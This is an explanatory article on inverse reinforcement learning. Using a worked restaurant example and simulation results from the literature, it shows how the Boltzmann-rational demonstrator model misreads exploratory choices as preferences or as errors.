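# How inverse reinforcement learning misreads exploration when it assumes a near-optimal demonstrator

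## How inverse reinforcement learning turns actions into evidence about reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to states, actions or outcomes, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, an observer instead watches a demonstrator (a person, an animal or a piece of software) and looks for the reward function that would explain its behaviour.

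The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) into AI research in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that control theorists had been working on essentially the same problem since the 1960s, under the name of inverse optimal control. Biologists have since used IRL to study animals, and engineers have used it for route planning and self-driving cars. Russell has argued for a broader use, in which machines could learn human preferences from human behaviour so that nobody would have to write them down.

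To infer a demonstrator's reward from its actions, inverse reinforcement learning needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator already knows which actions are best and departs from them only by random error, but many real demonstrators are still learning this.

### A diner, two dishes and an action value

Every Friday, a diner goes to the same restaurant and chooses between the lasagne, an old favourite, and the stew, which the diner has never tried. The *state* is the situation in which the diner chooses (Friday evening, menu in hand). The *actions* are the two possible orders. The *reward* is how much the diner enjoys the meal, say 7 out of 10 for the lasagne. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The states, actions and reward, together with a description of how actions change the state, form a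 Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for IRL.

An action can matter for what it leads to as well as for what it brings at once. The *action value* Q(s, a) captures both: it is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing optimally from then on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over b of Q(s′, b) ]

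Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states. For a diner who has eaten both dishes many times, tonight's order makes no difference to next Friday, so the second term is equal for lasagne and stew. The difference between their action values is then the difference in enjoyment. An observer can infer the diner's taste directly from the choice in this case, but not when tonight's order changes what the diner will know next Friday.

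### From an order to a belief about taste

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the demonstrator's actions as evidence and the reward function as the unknown. Their reason was that behaviour rarely singles out one reward function. Several quite different ones can make the same policy optimal, so the sensible output is a probability distribution over reward functions, which Bayes' rule supplies. Write D for the observed states and actions:

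P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is what the observer believed beforehand, and P(D | R), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing this behaviour from a demonstrator with reward function R. Everything psychological sits in the likelihood. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b))

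The sum runs over all actions b available to the demonstrator. The rationality parameter beta sets how much of the probability goes to the best action. When beta is zero, the demonstrator picks at random, and as beta grows without limit, the probability of an error approaches zero.

Suppose the observer knows that the lasagne is worth 7 to the diner and thinks the stew is equally likely to be worth 8 or 6. The diner orders the stew.

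| Beta | Chance that the diner orders the dish worth one point more | Probability that the stew is worth 8, after one stew order | The same, after three stew orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | over 99.999% |

Each order of stew multiplies the odds in favour of "worth 8" by e to the power beta, and each order of lasagne divides them by the same number. That number is about 2.7 at a beta of 1 and about 148 at a beta of 5. The same meal can therefore be weak or nearly conclusive evidence depending on beta, which describes only the diner's competence.

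Choices alone also can't separate beta from the size of the rewards. Only the product of beta and Q enters the formula, so doubling every reward and halving beta leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A demonstrator who pursues a strong preference carelessly can therefore make the same choices as one who pursues a mild preference carefully. Adding a constant to all the action values in a state also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some methods fix beta in advance. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, instead gave it a prior distribution and estimated it along with the reward.

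### Why the exponential

The Boltzmann model is popular partly because it tolerates mistakes. If the observer instead assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator, every chosen action must have been at least as good as the alternatives, so a single mistake permanently rules out the true reward function. Under the Boltzmann model, the same mistake only lowers that function's probability. The model is also convenient to compute with, because the environment's transition probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one exponential formula can cover demonstrations, pairwise comparisons, a person pushing a robot's arm aside and a person switching the robot off, if the observer treats each as a choice from some set of options.

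None of that explains why the curve should be exponential. Ramachandran and Amir offered little beyond its fitting their assumptions and being easy to reason with, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called the way the exponential term entered the earlier model an "ad hoc choice" and probably its weakest point. Jeon and colleagues supply a derivation. It begins from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*: they settle for an option that is good enough and do not hold out for the best. Put as an equation, the chooser's average reward falls short of the maximum by some amount ε:

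Σ p(c) · r(c) = max r − ε

This equation fixes the probabilities when there are two dishes with a known gap between them, but not when there are three. If the menu holds dishes worth 7, 6 and 5 and the diner averages 6.5, the diner might split evenly between the best two, or might order the best dish three times in four and the worst one otherwise. Jeon and colleagues choose among such distributions using the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the constraint, because any narrower one would assume information that the observer does not have.

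We maximise the entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), subject to the constraint above and to the probabilities summing to one, with a Lagrange multiplier β on the reward constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero gives log p(c) = β · r(c) + constant, which is the Boltzmann distribution. β is the rate at which the maximum entropy falls as the required average reward rises. For the three dishes, β is about 0.83, and the diner orders them 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 per cent of the time.

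Average reward rises steadily with beta, so each shortfall ε corresponds to exactly one beta. Beta is very large when the shortfall is near zero, zero when the shortfall equals that of random ordering, and negative when the shortfall is larger than that. The extreme case is a diner who reliably orders the dish they like least.

This argument is reasonable for an observer who knows only how far the demonstrator falls short on average. It gives the guess that assumes the least beyond that fact, which may not match how anyone actually chooses. If the observer also knows that the diner has never tasted the stew, that affects which errors to expect, and an observer who maximises entropy without including it ignores relevant information.

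Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the Boltzmann model as one of the three behavioural models on which most of the field relies. The others are strict optimality and causal entropy maximisation, which assumes the demonstrator wants both reward and some randomness in its own behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues still call the Boltzmann model "standard" in 2026. Skalse and Abate add that all three are *misspecified* for people, meaning that the observer's model of the demonstrator does not match how the demonstrator actually chooses. They doubt that anyone will ever write down a model of human behaviour that avoids this problem outside narrow domains. Since some mismatch is therefore likely, it matters which kinds lead the observer to infer the wrong reward.

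### Three assumptions that exploration breaks

Q in the Boltzmann formula is the true action value, computed from the true reward function and the true workings of the environment. The model therefore assumes that **the demonstrator knows these values** and treats errors as noise added to that knowledge. When *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, introduces the formula, it states that the expert knows the reward function. But the diner can only guess the value of a stew they haven't tried.

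The model also assumes that **the policy is stationary**, meaning that the demonstrator's rule for choosing actions does not change while the observer is watching. Ramachandran and Amir required a policy that stays the same over time and does not depend on what the demonstrator did or saw earlier. They explicitly excluded a demonstrator that explores with an epsilon-greedy rule, which usually takes the best-looking action but occasionally takes a random one. They did allow a demonstrator that had finished learning, and one of their simulated experts learned by trial and error until it was reasonably close to the best policy. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, later called stationarity a strong assumption because people get better at a new task while they are demonstrating it.

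Finally, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the actions to get the likelihood of the whole record, which assumes that **the errors are independent**. For the diner, this means that only the number of times they chose each dish matters. One stew followed by nine lasagnes gives the same posterior as nine lasagnes followed by one stew, although most people would assume the first diner tried the stew and didn't like it, and the second had only just got round to trying it.

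Ramachandran and Amir derived independence from stationarity, but the derivation also depends on the demonstrator knowing the rewards. Suppose a diner would rate the stew at 8 but has read a bad review and never orders it. The diner's policy never changes. If the diner orders lasagne ten times in a row, all ten orders reflect the same mistaken belief, but an observer with a beta of 1 counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence and ends up with odds of about 22,000 to 1 that the stew is the worse dish.

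### Bandits, regret and ways of exploring

The simplest setting in which a demonstrator has something to learn is the *bandit*, named after the slot machine. Each round, the demonstrator chooses one of several options, or arms, whose average payoffs are unknown at first. The diner's Friday choices are a bandit with two arms.

*Regret* measures the reward a demonstrator loses while learning. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard definition, which is the reward that always choosing the best arm would have brought over T rounds, minus the demonstrator's expected reward. This equals the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap (how far its average reward lies below the best arm's) multiplied by the expected number of times the demonstrator chooses it. If the stew is worth 8 and the lasagne 7, choosing the lasagne on six of twenty Fridays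 gives a regret of 6. A low-regret demonstrator is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Such a demonstrator may still choose badly for quite a while at the start.

A demonstrator that is still learning the rewards has to explore to keep its regret low. An *exploratory action* is one that the demonstrator chooses at least partly to learn from the result. Before first tasting the stew, the diner's *belief state*, the probabilities the diner assigns to what is still unknown, might put 40 per cent on the stew being worth 8 and 60 per cent on its being worth 6. The average is 6.8, slightly less than the lasagne's 7, so a diner with one evening left should order the lasagne. With ten Fridays left and no discounting, ordering lasagne every week brings 70 points. Ordering the stew once and then sticking with the better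 dish brings 73.4 on average, because a 40 per cent chance of one extra point on each of the nine later visits outweighs the 0.2 points given up on the first. The Boltzmann model assumes that the demonstrator already knows both values, so it can explain ordering the stew only as a liking for stew or as a mistake.

Choosing an option because it is uncertain is *directed exploration*. The best-known method is the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff so far and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the arm is tried more often. In the basic version that Guo and colleagues give, it is the square root of 2 · log T / n, where n is the number of times the demonstrator has tried the arm. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and T is 100, a lasagne eaten twenty times with an average of 0.7 scores 0.7 + 0.68 = 1.38. A stew eaten twice with an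 average of 0.5 scores 0.5 + 2.15 = 2.65, so the rule picks the stew. An untried arm gets an infinite bonus, so the rule tries every arm once before repeating any.

*Random exploration* adds randomness to choice and gains information as a by-product. Examples include epsilon-greedy choice and explore-then-commit, which samples the arms at random for a set number of rounds and then sticks with whichever did best. A subtler case is a learner that follows the Boltzmann formula but uses its current *estimates* in place of the true values, which is how Giles and Chan built their simulated learners. On any single evening, its choice rule has exactly the form that the observer expects, but the estimates in it are wrong and change over time.

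### What there is to find out

So far, the diner has been unsure of their own taste. Giles and Chan give the example of someone using a music recommender who cannot say how much they like a genre until they have heard some of it. In both cases, the demonstrator is still learning the reward that the observer is trying to infer, so early choices carry little information about it.

A demonstrator can also know its tastes perfectly but be unsure what outcomes its actions will produce. A diner may love mild food but not know what this kitchen means by "medium". Giles and Chan's example is a person demonstrating a robotics task who improves as they learn how the equipment responds. Bandit problems don't clearly separate uncertainty about tastes from uncertainty about the world, because an arm's average payoff can represent either a taste or a fact about the machine. In problems with many states,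 the two are distinct, and an observer who wants only the reward function has to separate what the demonstrator likes from what it believed its actions would do.

The demonstrator may also be unsure about the current state of the world. The diner knows what fresh fish is worth and that the kitchen gets a delivery most Fridays, but does not know whether one came today, and so asks the waiter. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, treats this as a planning problem for an agent that has a complete model of its environment but only partial observations of it. Such an agent plans over belief states, and its best plan can include asking. Its information-gathering may not decrease with experience, because a diner who has learned their own tastes and how the kitchen works still has to find out each Friday whether the fish is fresh. Waiting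 for the demonstrator to become an expert therefore does not help the observer.

### Russell's question

Inverse reinforcement learning did not originally assume that the demonstrator had finished learning. Guo and colleagues recall that Russell asked in a 1998 abstract whether an observer could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Most later work studied behaviour after learning. This is arguably harder in one respect, because a diner who has settled on the stew shows that they prefer it to the lasagne, but not by how much. The time they took to give up on the lasagne depends on the size of that difference.

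While a demonstrator is still learning, its estimate of an option's value can differ from the true value, so reward inference could target either one. The expert setting hides this ambiguity. Guo and colleagues try to recover the true average payoffs, while *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) targets the demonstrator's internal estimates of the gaps between payoffs during the rounds when it is still exploring. Russell returns to the question with Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and Gould in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). They model the demonstrator either as a no-regret learner or as one whose policy converges over time to the optimal Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring its reward function, and prove that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

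## How one exploratory choice is read as a preference or as an error

Suppose a diner has ten meals left at a restaurant that serves two dishes. The diner knows from experience that dish A is worth 0.6 per meal. The diner has never tried dish B and believes it is worth 1 per meal with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Eating it once will reveal which. The diner wants the highest total value over the ten meals and makes no mistakes in choosing dishes.

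Ordering A every time brings 10 × 0.6 = 6. If the diner starts with B and it is worth 1, the diner keeps ordering it and collects 10. If B is worth 0, the diner gets nothing from the first meal, goes back to A and collects 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. The average is

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5.4 = 7.24

A diner who has tasted B can expect 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76 from every later meal, while one who keeps to A gets 0.6. Each meal the diner waits before trying B therefore lowers the expected total by 0.16, so the best plan is to try B at once.

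B turns out to be worth 0, so the diner orders B once and then A nine times. All ten choices were right given what the diner knew at the time. An observer who uses the Boltzmann-rational model can explain the first order only by raising the estimate of B's value or by lowering beta.

### Reading the first order as a preference

Take an observer who knows that A is worth 0.6 and that B is worth either 1 or 0, gives those two possibilities even odds, and has fixed beta at 10. The probability of the first order is then

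if B is worth 1: e^10 / (e^10 + e^6) = 0.982

if B is worth 0: e^0 / (e^0 + e^6) = 0.0025

The ratio of the unrounded probabilities is about 397, so the first order favors B being worth 1 by about 397 to 1. Each later order of A is evidence against that, by 0.9975 / 0.018, or about 55 to 1.

| Record so far | Odds | Probability the observer gives to "B is worth 1" |
|---|---|---|
| B | 397 to 1 for | 99.7% |
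| B, A | 7 to 1 for | 88% |
| B, A, A | 8 to 1 against | 11% |
| B, A, A, A | 430 to 1 against | 0.2% |

The diner tries B at the first meal, dislikes it and goes back to A at the second, but the observer is still 88 per cent sure that B is the better dish. Two orders of A are needed to outweigh the one order of B. By the tenth meal the odds against B are more than ten trillion to one, so the early error no longer matters.

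A long record often makes up for a bad model in this way. In simulations for *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), an observer that assumed a perfectly optimal demonstrator sometimes did better than one that tried to learn the demonstrator's biases. The paper's suggested explanation is that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the most rewarding place reveals where it is, even by an odd route. Copying the most frequent choice is an even cruder method, but it can work too. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a retrospective on a paper about robots that assist people with bandit problems, reports that a robot can do well this way if the person knows what each option is worth and nearly always picks the best. Our diner didn't know this at the start, but the same rule picks A from the third meal on.

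This misreading does harm when the observer has to act early. An assistant might watch the first order, conclude that the diner likes B, and order B for the other nine meals. Over many such diners, it would average 0.4 per meal. Ordering A without watching first would have averaged 0.6, and diners choosing for themselves would have averaged 0.76. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same pattern in simulated people with systematic biases such as short-sightedness. An observer that treated them as Boltzmann-rational with a beta of 10 could end up with worse beliefs about the reward than if it had ignored their behaviour.

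A related failure occurs when demonstrators hold false beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) studied users who act almost optimally given a mistaken idea of how the environment responds. Standard IRL assumes that their idea is right, so it learns incorrect rewards. The diner's case is arguably harder for the observer because the diner believes nothing false. A 40 per cent chance may have been a good estimate even though B turned out badly.

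### What happens to the size of the preference

Most observers don't start with just two candidate values for B. They estimate the gap between the dishes from the whole record. The diner ordered A in nine meals out of ten, and the Boltzmann model with a beta of 10 gives that frequency when

gap = ln(9) / 10 = 0.22

The true gap is 0.6. The observer has correctly worked out which dish is better but has put B at 0.38 when it is worth nothing. (That this is close to the diner's original expectation of 0.4 is a coincidence. A record of twenty meals would have put B at 0.31.)

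The estimated size of the preference is wrong because the Boltzmann model uses the frequency of errors to measure how much the demonstrator cares. Under this model, someone who orders the worse dish one time in ten finds the dishes more similar than someone who does so one time in a thousand. When errors do depend on the stakes in this way, they are useful. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems a Boltzmann demonstrator reveals its reward function completely while a perfectly rational one reveals nothing, because the rational one behaves identically whether the stakes are large or small. But the diner's single order of B had nothing to do with how similar the dishes were, and it makes up a tenth of the record only because the record has ten meals in it.

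### Reading the first order as an error

Now suppose that the observer knows the gap is 0.6, perhaps because the diner rated both dishes afterwards, and wants to estimate how reliable the diner is. The same frequency of nine in ten gives

beta = ln(9) / 0.6 = 3.7

The diner made no mistake, but the observer has concluded that the diner picks the worse of two quite different dishes 10 per cent of the time. The model with this beta also predicts that the diner will keep ordering B in about one meal out of ten indefinitely, although the diner has finished with it.

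The best-fitting beta of 3.7 depends on how B happened to taste and how long the observer watched, so it is hard to say what it measures. If B had turned out to be worth 1, the same diner following the same plan would have ordered B ten times in a row, and the best-fitting beta would have been infinite.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) point out in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that the Boltzmann probability of an action depends only on its true value, not on how much effort the agent needs to find that value. They simulated five agents in a maze that differed in how far ahead they searched, from one step to twenty. The betas fitted to the five did not differ significantly, although the agents differed a lot in ability. The Boltzmann model predicted their next moves correctly 20 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a model that estimated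 search depth directly. Jacob and colleagues had built the agents to match their own model, so the comparison was bound to favour it, but the result does show that beta can miss a real limitation, whereas in the diner's case it registers one that doesn't exist.

Economists use the same formula without treating any choice as an error. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a version in which the chooser always takes the option that is best at that moment, but each option's value includes a random shock that the chooser can see and the observer can't. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like, the observer sees exactly the Boltzmann probabilities, with beta equal to one divided by the scale of the shocks. On this account, the diner chose B because of a passing craving. The arithmetic and the prediction stay the same,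 since a craving that occurred once in ten meals should occur again.

### What a beta that is too low does later

An observer who has settled on a beta of 3.7 will probably use it for the diner's other choices too. Suppose the menu gains two more dishes, C and D, both of which the diner knows well. The observer knows that they differ by 0.3 but not which is better. The diner orders C. With a beta of 10, this is evidence of about 20 to 1 (e^3) that the diner prefers C. With a beta of 3.7, it is only about 3 to 1. Because of the diner's one sensible experiment with B, the observer now needs almost three times as many choices to become equally sure of a preference.

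*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The paper's model, which allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café overall. A model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat one of the three choices as noise, which also makes its predictions of future choices vague.

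Still, a beta that is too low usually does less damage than one that is too high. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports this result in simulated grid worlds and includes a proof of why it occurs. If the demonstrator is optimal, the true reward function fits the data best (possibly tied with others) whatever beta the observer assumes. But if the demonstrator makes a choice that is worse under the true reward, the model's probability for that choice shrinks exponentially as the assumed beta grows. For the diner's first order, when B is worth 0, that probability is 35 per cent at a beta of 1, 10 per cent at 3.7 and 0.25 per cent at 10. An observer who must use the Boltzmann model on a demonstrator who may be exploring should therefore err towards a low beta.

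That advice reduces the damage but doesn't make the model correct. Ghosal and colleagues also fitted beta to simulated people with several biases. This helped with short-sighted people but not with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about the results of their actions. For those people, the best-fitting beta varied from one reward function to another, so a value estimated on one task didn't carry over well to the next. Of the biases they tested, this optimism or pessimism is the closest to the diner's situation, because the choices depend on beliefs about outcomes that the observer has left out.

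### One product and two unknowns

The gap of 0.22 and the beta of 3.7 come from the same equation. The record fixes only the product:

beta × gap = ln(9) = 2.2

An observer that fixes in advance how reliably the diner chooses the preferred dish will infer a weak preference from the choice. One that instead fixes the strength of the preference will infer that the diner is careless. An observer that estimates both will infer some mixture of the two, in proportions that depend on its prior.

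A perfect fit to the observed behaviour doesn't help us choose between the two readings. Rawat and Rust show this with a deliberately trivial estimator that sets each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The estimator reproduces the behaviour exactly in any problem but generally gets the rewards wrong. For the diner, with beta at 1, it gives a reward gap of 2.2.

The observer needs outside information about one of the two numbers to separate them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that beta cannot be identified without a calibration reward function, meaning a task in which the observer already knows the person's goal. Ghosal and colleagues told people which reward to pursue, collected their responses and chose the beta that fitted best. In their simulations, four such rewards with five responses each were enough for a good estimate.

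This kind of calibration could easily make matters worse for an exploring demonstrator. If the observer tells the diner what every dish on a practice menu is worth, the diner has nothing to learn and picks the best dish almost every time. The observer correctly concludes that the diner is very reliable and sets beta high. It then uses the same beta for the real menu, where the diner does have something to learn, and reads the first order of B as near-proof of a preference. The estimate of beta is accurate, but the observer wrongly assumes that the diner also knows the values of the dishes on the real menu.

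Another option is to set a minimum error rate. The survey describes a variant in which the person follows the Boltzmann model 90 per cent of the time and chooses completely at random otherwise. With a beta of 10, this reduces the evidence from the first order from 397:1 to 18:1, and the evidence from each order of A from 55:1 to 14:1. After two meals the observer is close to undecided about B, instead of 88 per cent sure of the wrong answer. The drawback is that every choice by a diner who does know the menu also counts for less.

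### An observer who expects exploration

A different observer knows that the diner has never tasted B and gives it a 40 per cent chance of being good. This observer works out the diner's plan, as at the start of this section, and finds that the diner orders B first whether it is worth 1 or 0, because the diner can't yet tell the difference. The first order is equally likely in both cases, so the observer's belief about B doesn't change.

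The second order shows whether the diner liked B, because a diner who did orders it again and one who didn't goes back to A. If the diner follows the plan without error, one order of A proves that B is worth 0. If the diner's choices after the tasting are noisy with a beta of 10, the order of A is evidence against B at 55 to 1, the same weight that the first observer gave it. The two observers agree about every meal from the second onwards, because by then the diner knows both values. They disagree only about the first meal, but after two meals the first observer's odds are 7 to 1 in favour of B and the second's are 55 to 1 against.

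Giles and Chan work through a similar case with fruit. One action usually yields an apple and the other usually yields a banana, and the demonstrator starts out not knowing the value of either action. Its first choice therefore doesn't show which fruit it likes, but its second does, because it tends to repeat an action that brought the fruit it likes and drop one that didn't. The second choice is informative even when both actions are equally likely to produce either fruit, because the demonstrator still reacts to the fruit it got. An expert who knew the odds were equal would have no reason to favour either action, so its choices would reveal nothing about which fruit it likes.

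The diner's first order still gives some information about the diner's beliefs. With ten meals left, trying B is worthwhile only if the chance that it is good exceeds about 13 per cent (with two meals left, even 40 per cent would not be enough). An observer who doesn't know the diner's beliefs can therefore infer that the diner gave B at least some chance of being good. Evans and colleagues describe a case of the same type, in which a person may be heading for a noodle shop that is closed. The route is evidence that the person likes noodles only if the person thinks the shop is open. If the diner's belief about B rests on something reliable, such as a friend's recommendation, the first order is also indirect evidence that B is good. That evidence is only as strong as the recommendation, which is probably much weaker than 397 to 1.

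Formally, this observer has added the diner's belief state to the description of the situation. Rawat and Rust note that extending their choice models to people who learn about rewards step by step requires the same addition, which makes the computation much heavier. Letting beta vary takes less computation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about training language models on people's comparisons of their outputs, proposes giving each judgement its own beta according to how reliable it is likely to be. Setting beta to 0 for the diner's first meal and 10 for the rest gives the same odds about B as the full model of exploration. But the observer would have to know which meals to discount, which requires some account of what the diner had and hadn't tried.

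### Why more of the same data does not help

The first observer's mistake about which dish is better faded within three meals because the extra data came from later in the same diner's experience. Adding more diners without lengthening the records would not have the same effect. Suppose many diners share the same tastes and beliefs, they all find that B is worth 0, and the observer pools their records. Each diner orders B once and then only A. If each record covers n meals, the proportion of A is (n − 1) / n, and the fitted product of beta and gap is ln(n − 1), regardless of the number of diners.

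| Meals observed per diner | Fitted gap, with beta fixed at 10 | Fitted beta, with the gap fixed at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 7.7 |
| 404 | 0.60 | 10 |

With two meals per diner, the observer concludes that the dishes are equally good, or that the diners are choosing at random. Observing a thousand diners instead of ten narrows the margin of error, which only makes the observer more confident in the same conclusion. If the observer sees just one meal per diner, every order is for B, and the fitted gap between the dishes grows without limit in B's favour.

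Longer records help, but slowly, because the estimated gap grows with the logarithm of their length. With a beta of 10, the observer would need 404 meals to reach the true gap of 0.6. The estimate would then keep rising, because the diner never orders B again.

The same thing happens when one diner keeps starting afresh. Suppose a traveller spends ten days in each town, always finds one familiar dish and one untried dish on the menu, and has the same beliefs as the diner about every untried dish. An observer sees only the first two meals in each of 100 towns. In about 60 towns, the traveller will order B and then A, and each time the observer will be 88 per cent sure of the wrong dish. Another 100 towns would add about 60 more mistakes, because the observer still wouldn't see a third meal in any town.

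### Exploration comes early and noise does not

Under the Boltzmann model with a fixed gap and beta, the diner's one order of B was equally likely to fall at any of the ten meals. In one record, an order of B at the first meal has a one-in-ten chance and is hardly suspicious. But if twenty diners each order B exactly once in ten meals, the chance that all of them do so at the first meal is one in 10^20 under independent noise. An observer who checked when the supposed errors occurred would see that something was wrong with the model. The usual fitting procedure doesn't use this timing, because the order of the meals drops out of the likelihood.

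Rawat and Rust call the independence of the shocks a restrictive assumption made for computational reasons. Some methods let shocks persist from one period to the next, but they are still burdensome to use. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, object to independence on behavioural grounds. Their example is a commuter who takes the same slightly longer route to work four days in a row. Even then, a Boltzmann model that knows the commuter's goal confidently predicts the shorter route on day five. Laidlaw and Dragan replace this model with a probability distribution over whole policies, so that seeing someone do something once raises the predicted probability that they will do it again.

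That suits habits, but trying an option can make an explorer less likely to choose it again. If the diner's situation looks the same at every meal, a model of this kind treats the first order of B as evidence that the diner tends to order B, and predicts a higher chance of B at the second meal. But a diner who has just found out that B is worth nothing is less likely to order it than at any time before.

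## How large the errors are when a learner is treated as an expert

Giles and Chan tested this mistake using simulated demonstrators that learn as they act. They gave records of the demonstrators' behavior to two kinds of observer, one that modeled the demonstrator as a learner and one that modeled it as a Boltzmann-rational expert. Because Giles and Chan had chosen the demonstrator's reward function themselves, they could check how much probability each observer assigned to it.

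### One simulated learner for each candidate reward

An observer who allows for learning has a circular problem. To predict the demonstrator's next action, it needs the demonstrator's current estimates. Those depend on the rewards the demonstrator has received so far, which are what the observer is trying to find out. Giles and Chan get round this by giving every candidate reward function its own simulated learner, with the same starting estimates as the real demonstrator. After each trajectory (one run through the task), the observer takes four steps:

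1. It converts each simulated learner's current estimates into action probabilities.
2. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that its simulated learner would have taken the observed actions.
3. It works out, for each candidate, what rewards the demonstrator would have collected on this trajectory if that candidate were true.
4. It updates each simulated learner on those rewards, using the demonstrator's learning rule.

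All the simulated learners follow the same path but collect different rewards along it, so their predictions diverge. A candidate gains probability when its learner's predictions match the real demonstrator's changes in behavior.

To use the method, the observer has to know the learning rule, beta and the starting estimates, and has to watch from the first trajectory. An observer who starts watching after ten trajectories doesn't know what estimates to give the simulated learners. The computation also grows with the number of candidates, which limited Giles and Chan to small problems.

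Their demonstrators keep an estimate Q̂(s, a) for every action in every state, starting at zero. After each trajectory, they move the estimate for each action they took towards a target:

Q̂(s, a) ← N/(N+1) · Q̂(s, a) + 1/(N+1) · target

N is the number of earlier times the demonstrator took that action in that state, so the estimate is a running average of the targets. In *Q-learning*, the target is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the next state's value. In *Direct Evaluation*, it is the discounted reward the demonstrator collected over the rest of the trajectory. *TD(λ)* blends the two, with λ = 0 giving Q-learning and λ = 1 giving Direct Evaluation.

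Suppose a demonstrator with no experience wanders for five steps and ends on a square worth 4. Direct Evaluation raises the estimates for all five steps at once. Q-learning raises only the last one, because the estimated value of every earlier square is still zero. The higher value then spreads back one step at a time on later visits. Both kinds of demonstrator apply the Boltzmann formula to their estimates.

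### Almost nothing learned from 181 trajectories

The main test used a slippery 5-by-5 grid with one hole and two reward squares. Each reward square could be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes 25 candidate reward functions, and the observer initially assigned each a probability of 4 per cent. The demonstrator was a Q-learner with a beta of 2, and Giles and Chan repeated the experiment 150 times.

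After 181 trajectories, the observer who mistook the learner for an expert assigned the true reward function an average probability of barely more than 4 per cent. An observer who made the opposite mistake, treating an expert as a learner, also ended up barely above 4 per cent.

An average near 4 per cent could mean that the observer finished each run undecided, or that it was almost certain of a wrong candidate in most runs and of the right one in a few. The second seems more likely, because Bayes' rule multiplies together evidence from hundreds of moves and usually ends up strongly favouring one candidate. That would be worse than indecision, because an undecided observer's probabilities would at least show that it hadn't learned anything.

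The earliest trajectories distorted the inference most. On the first one, all the learner's estimates are zero, so it moves at random. An observer who assumes expertise must explain this movement with a reward function, and probably favours candidates with two small rewards, since an expert with little to gain would also wander. As the learner improves, it behaves more like the expert the observer assumes, so each new trajectory is better evidence. But the early trajectories stay in the product of likelihoods and continue to bias the estimate.

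Giles and Chan take this as support for the common experimental practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them. That works if people finish learning during the rehearsal, but it discards data that a better model could use. When the observer correctly modelled how the Direct Evaluation learners learned, information about the reward spiked early on. Giles and Chan suggest that a change in behaviour is easier to trace to a particular experience when the demonstrator has had only a few.

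### A wrong learning rule costs much less

A real observer will rarely know exactly how someone learns, so Giles and Chan also gave the observer the right kind of model with the wrong λ. When the demonstrator's λ was 0.5, the observer put at least 20 per cent probability on the true reward function for every assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. That is five times the starting probability, but it leaves up to 80 per cent on wrong reward functions.

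The observer did better than 4 per cent with every combination. Only the most extreme mismatches were about as bad as assuming an expert. In this grid, the observer gained more from knowing that the demonstrator was learning than from knowing exactly how it was learning. Plots in the appendix suggest that inference from learners depends less on beta than inference from experts does, but Giles and Chan didn't test this directly because the observer always had the correct beta.

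### Why a learner can reveal more than an expert

When the observer's model is right, a learner can be more informative than an expert. In Giles and Chan's apple-and-banana example, whether this happens depends on ε, the probability that an action produces the fruit that the other action usually produces. The observer sees two choices and the fruit that followed the first.

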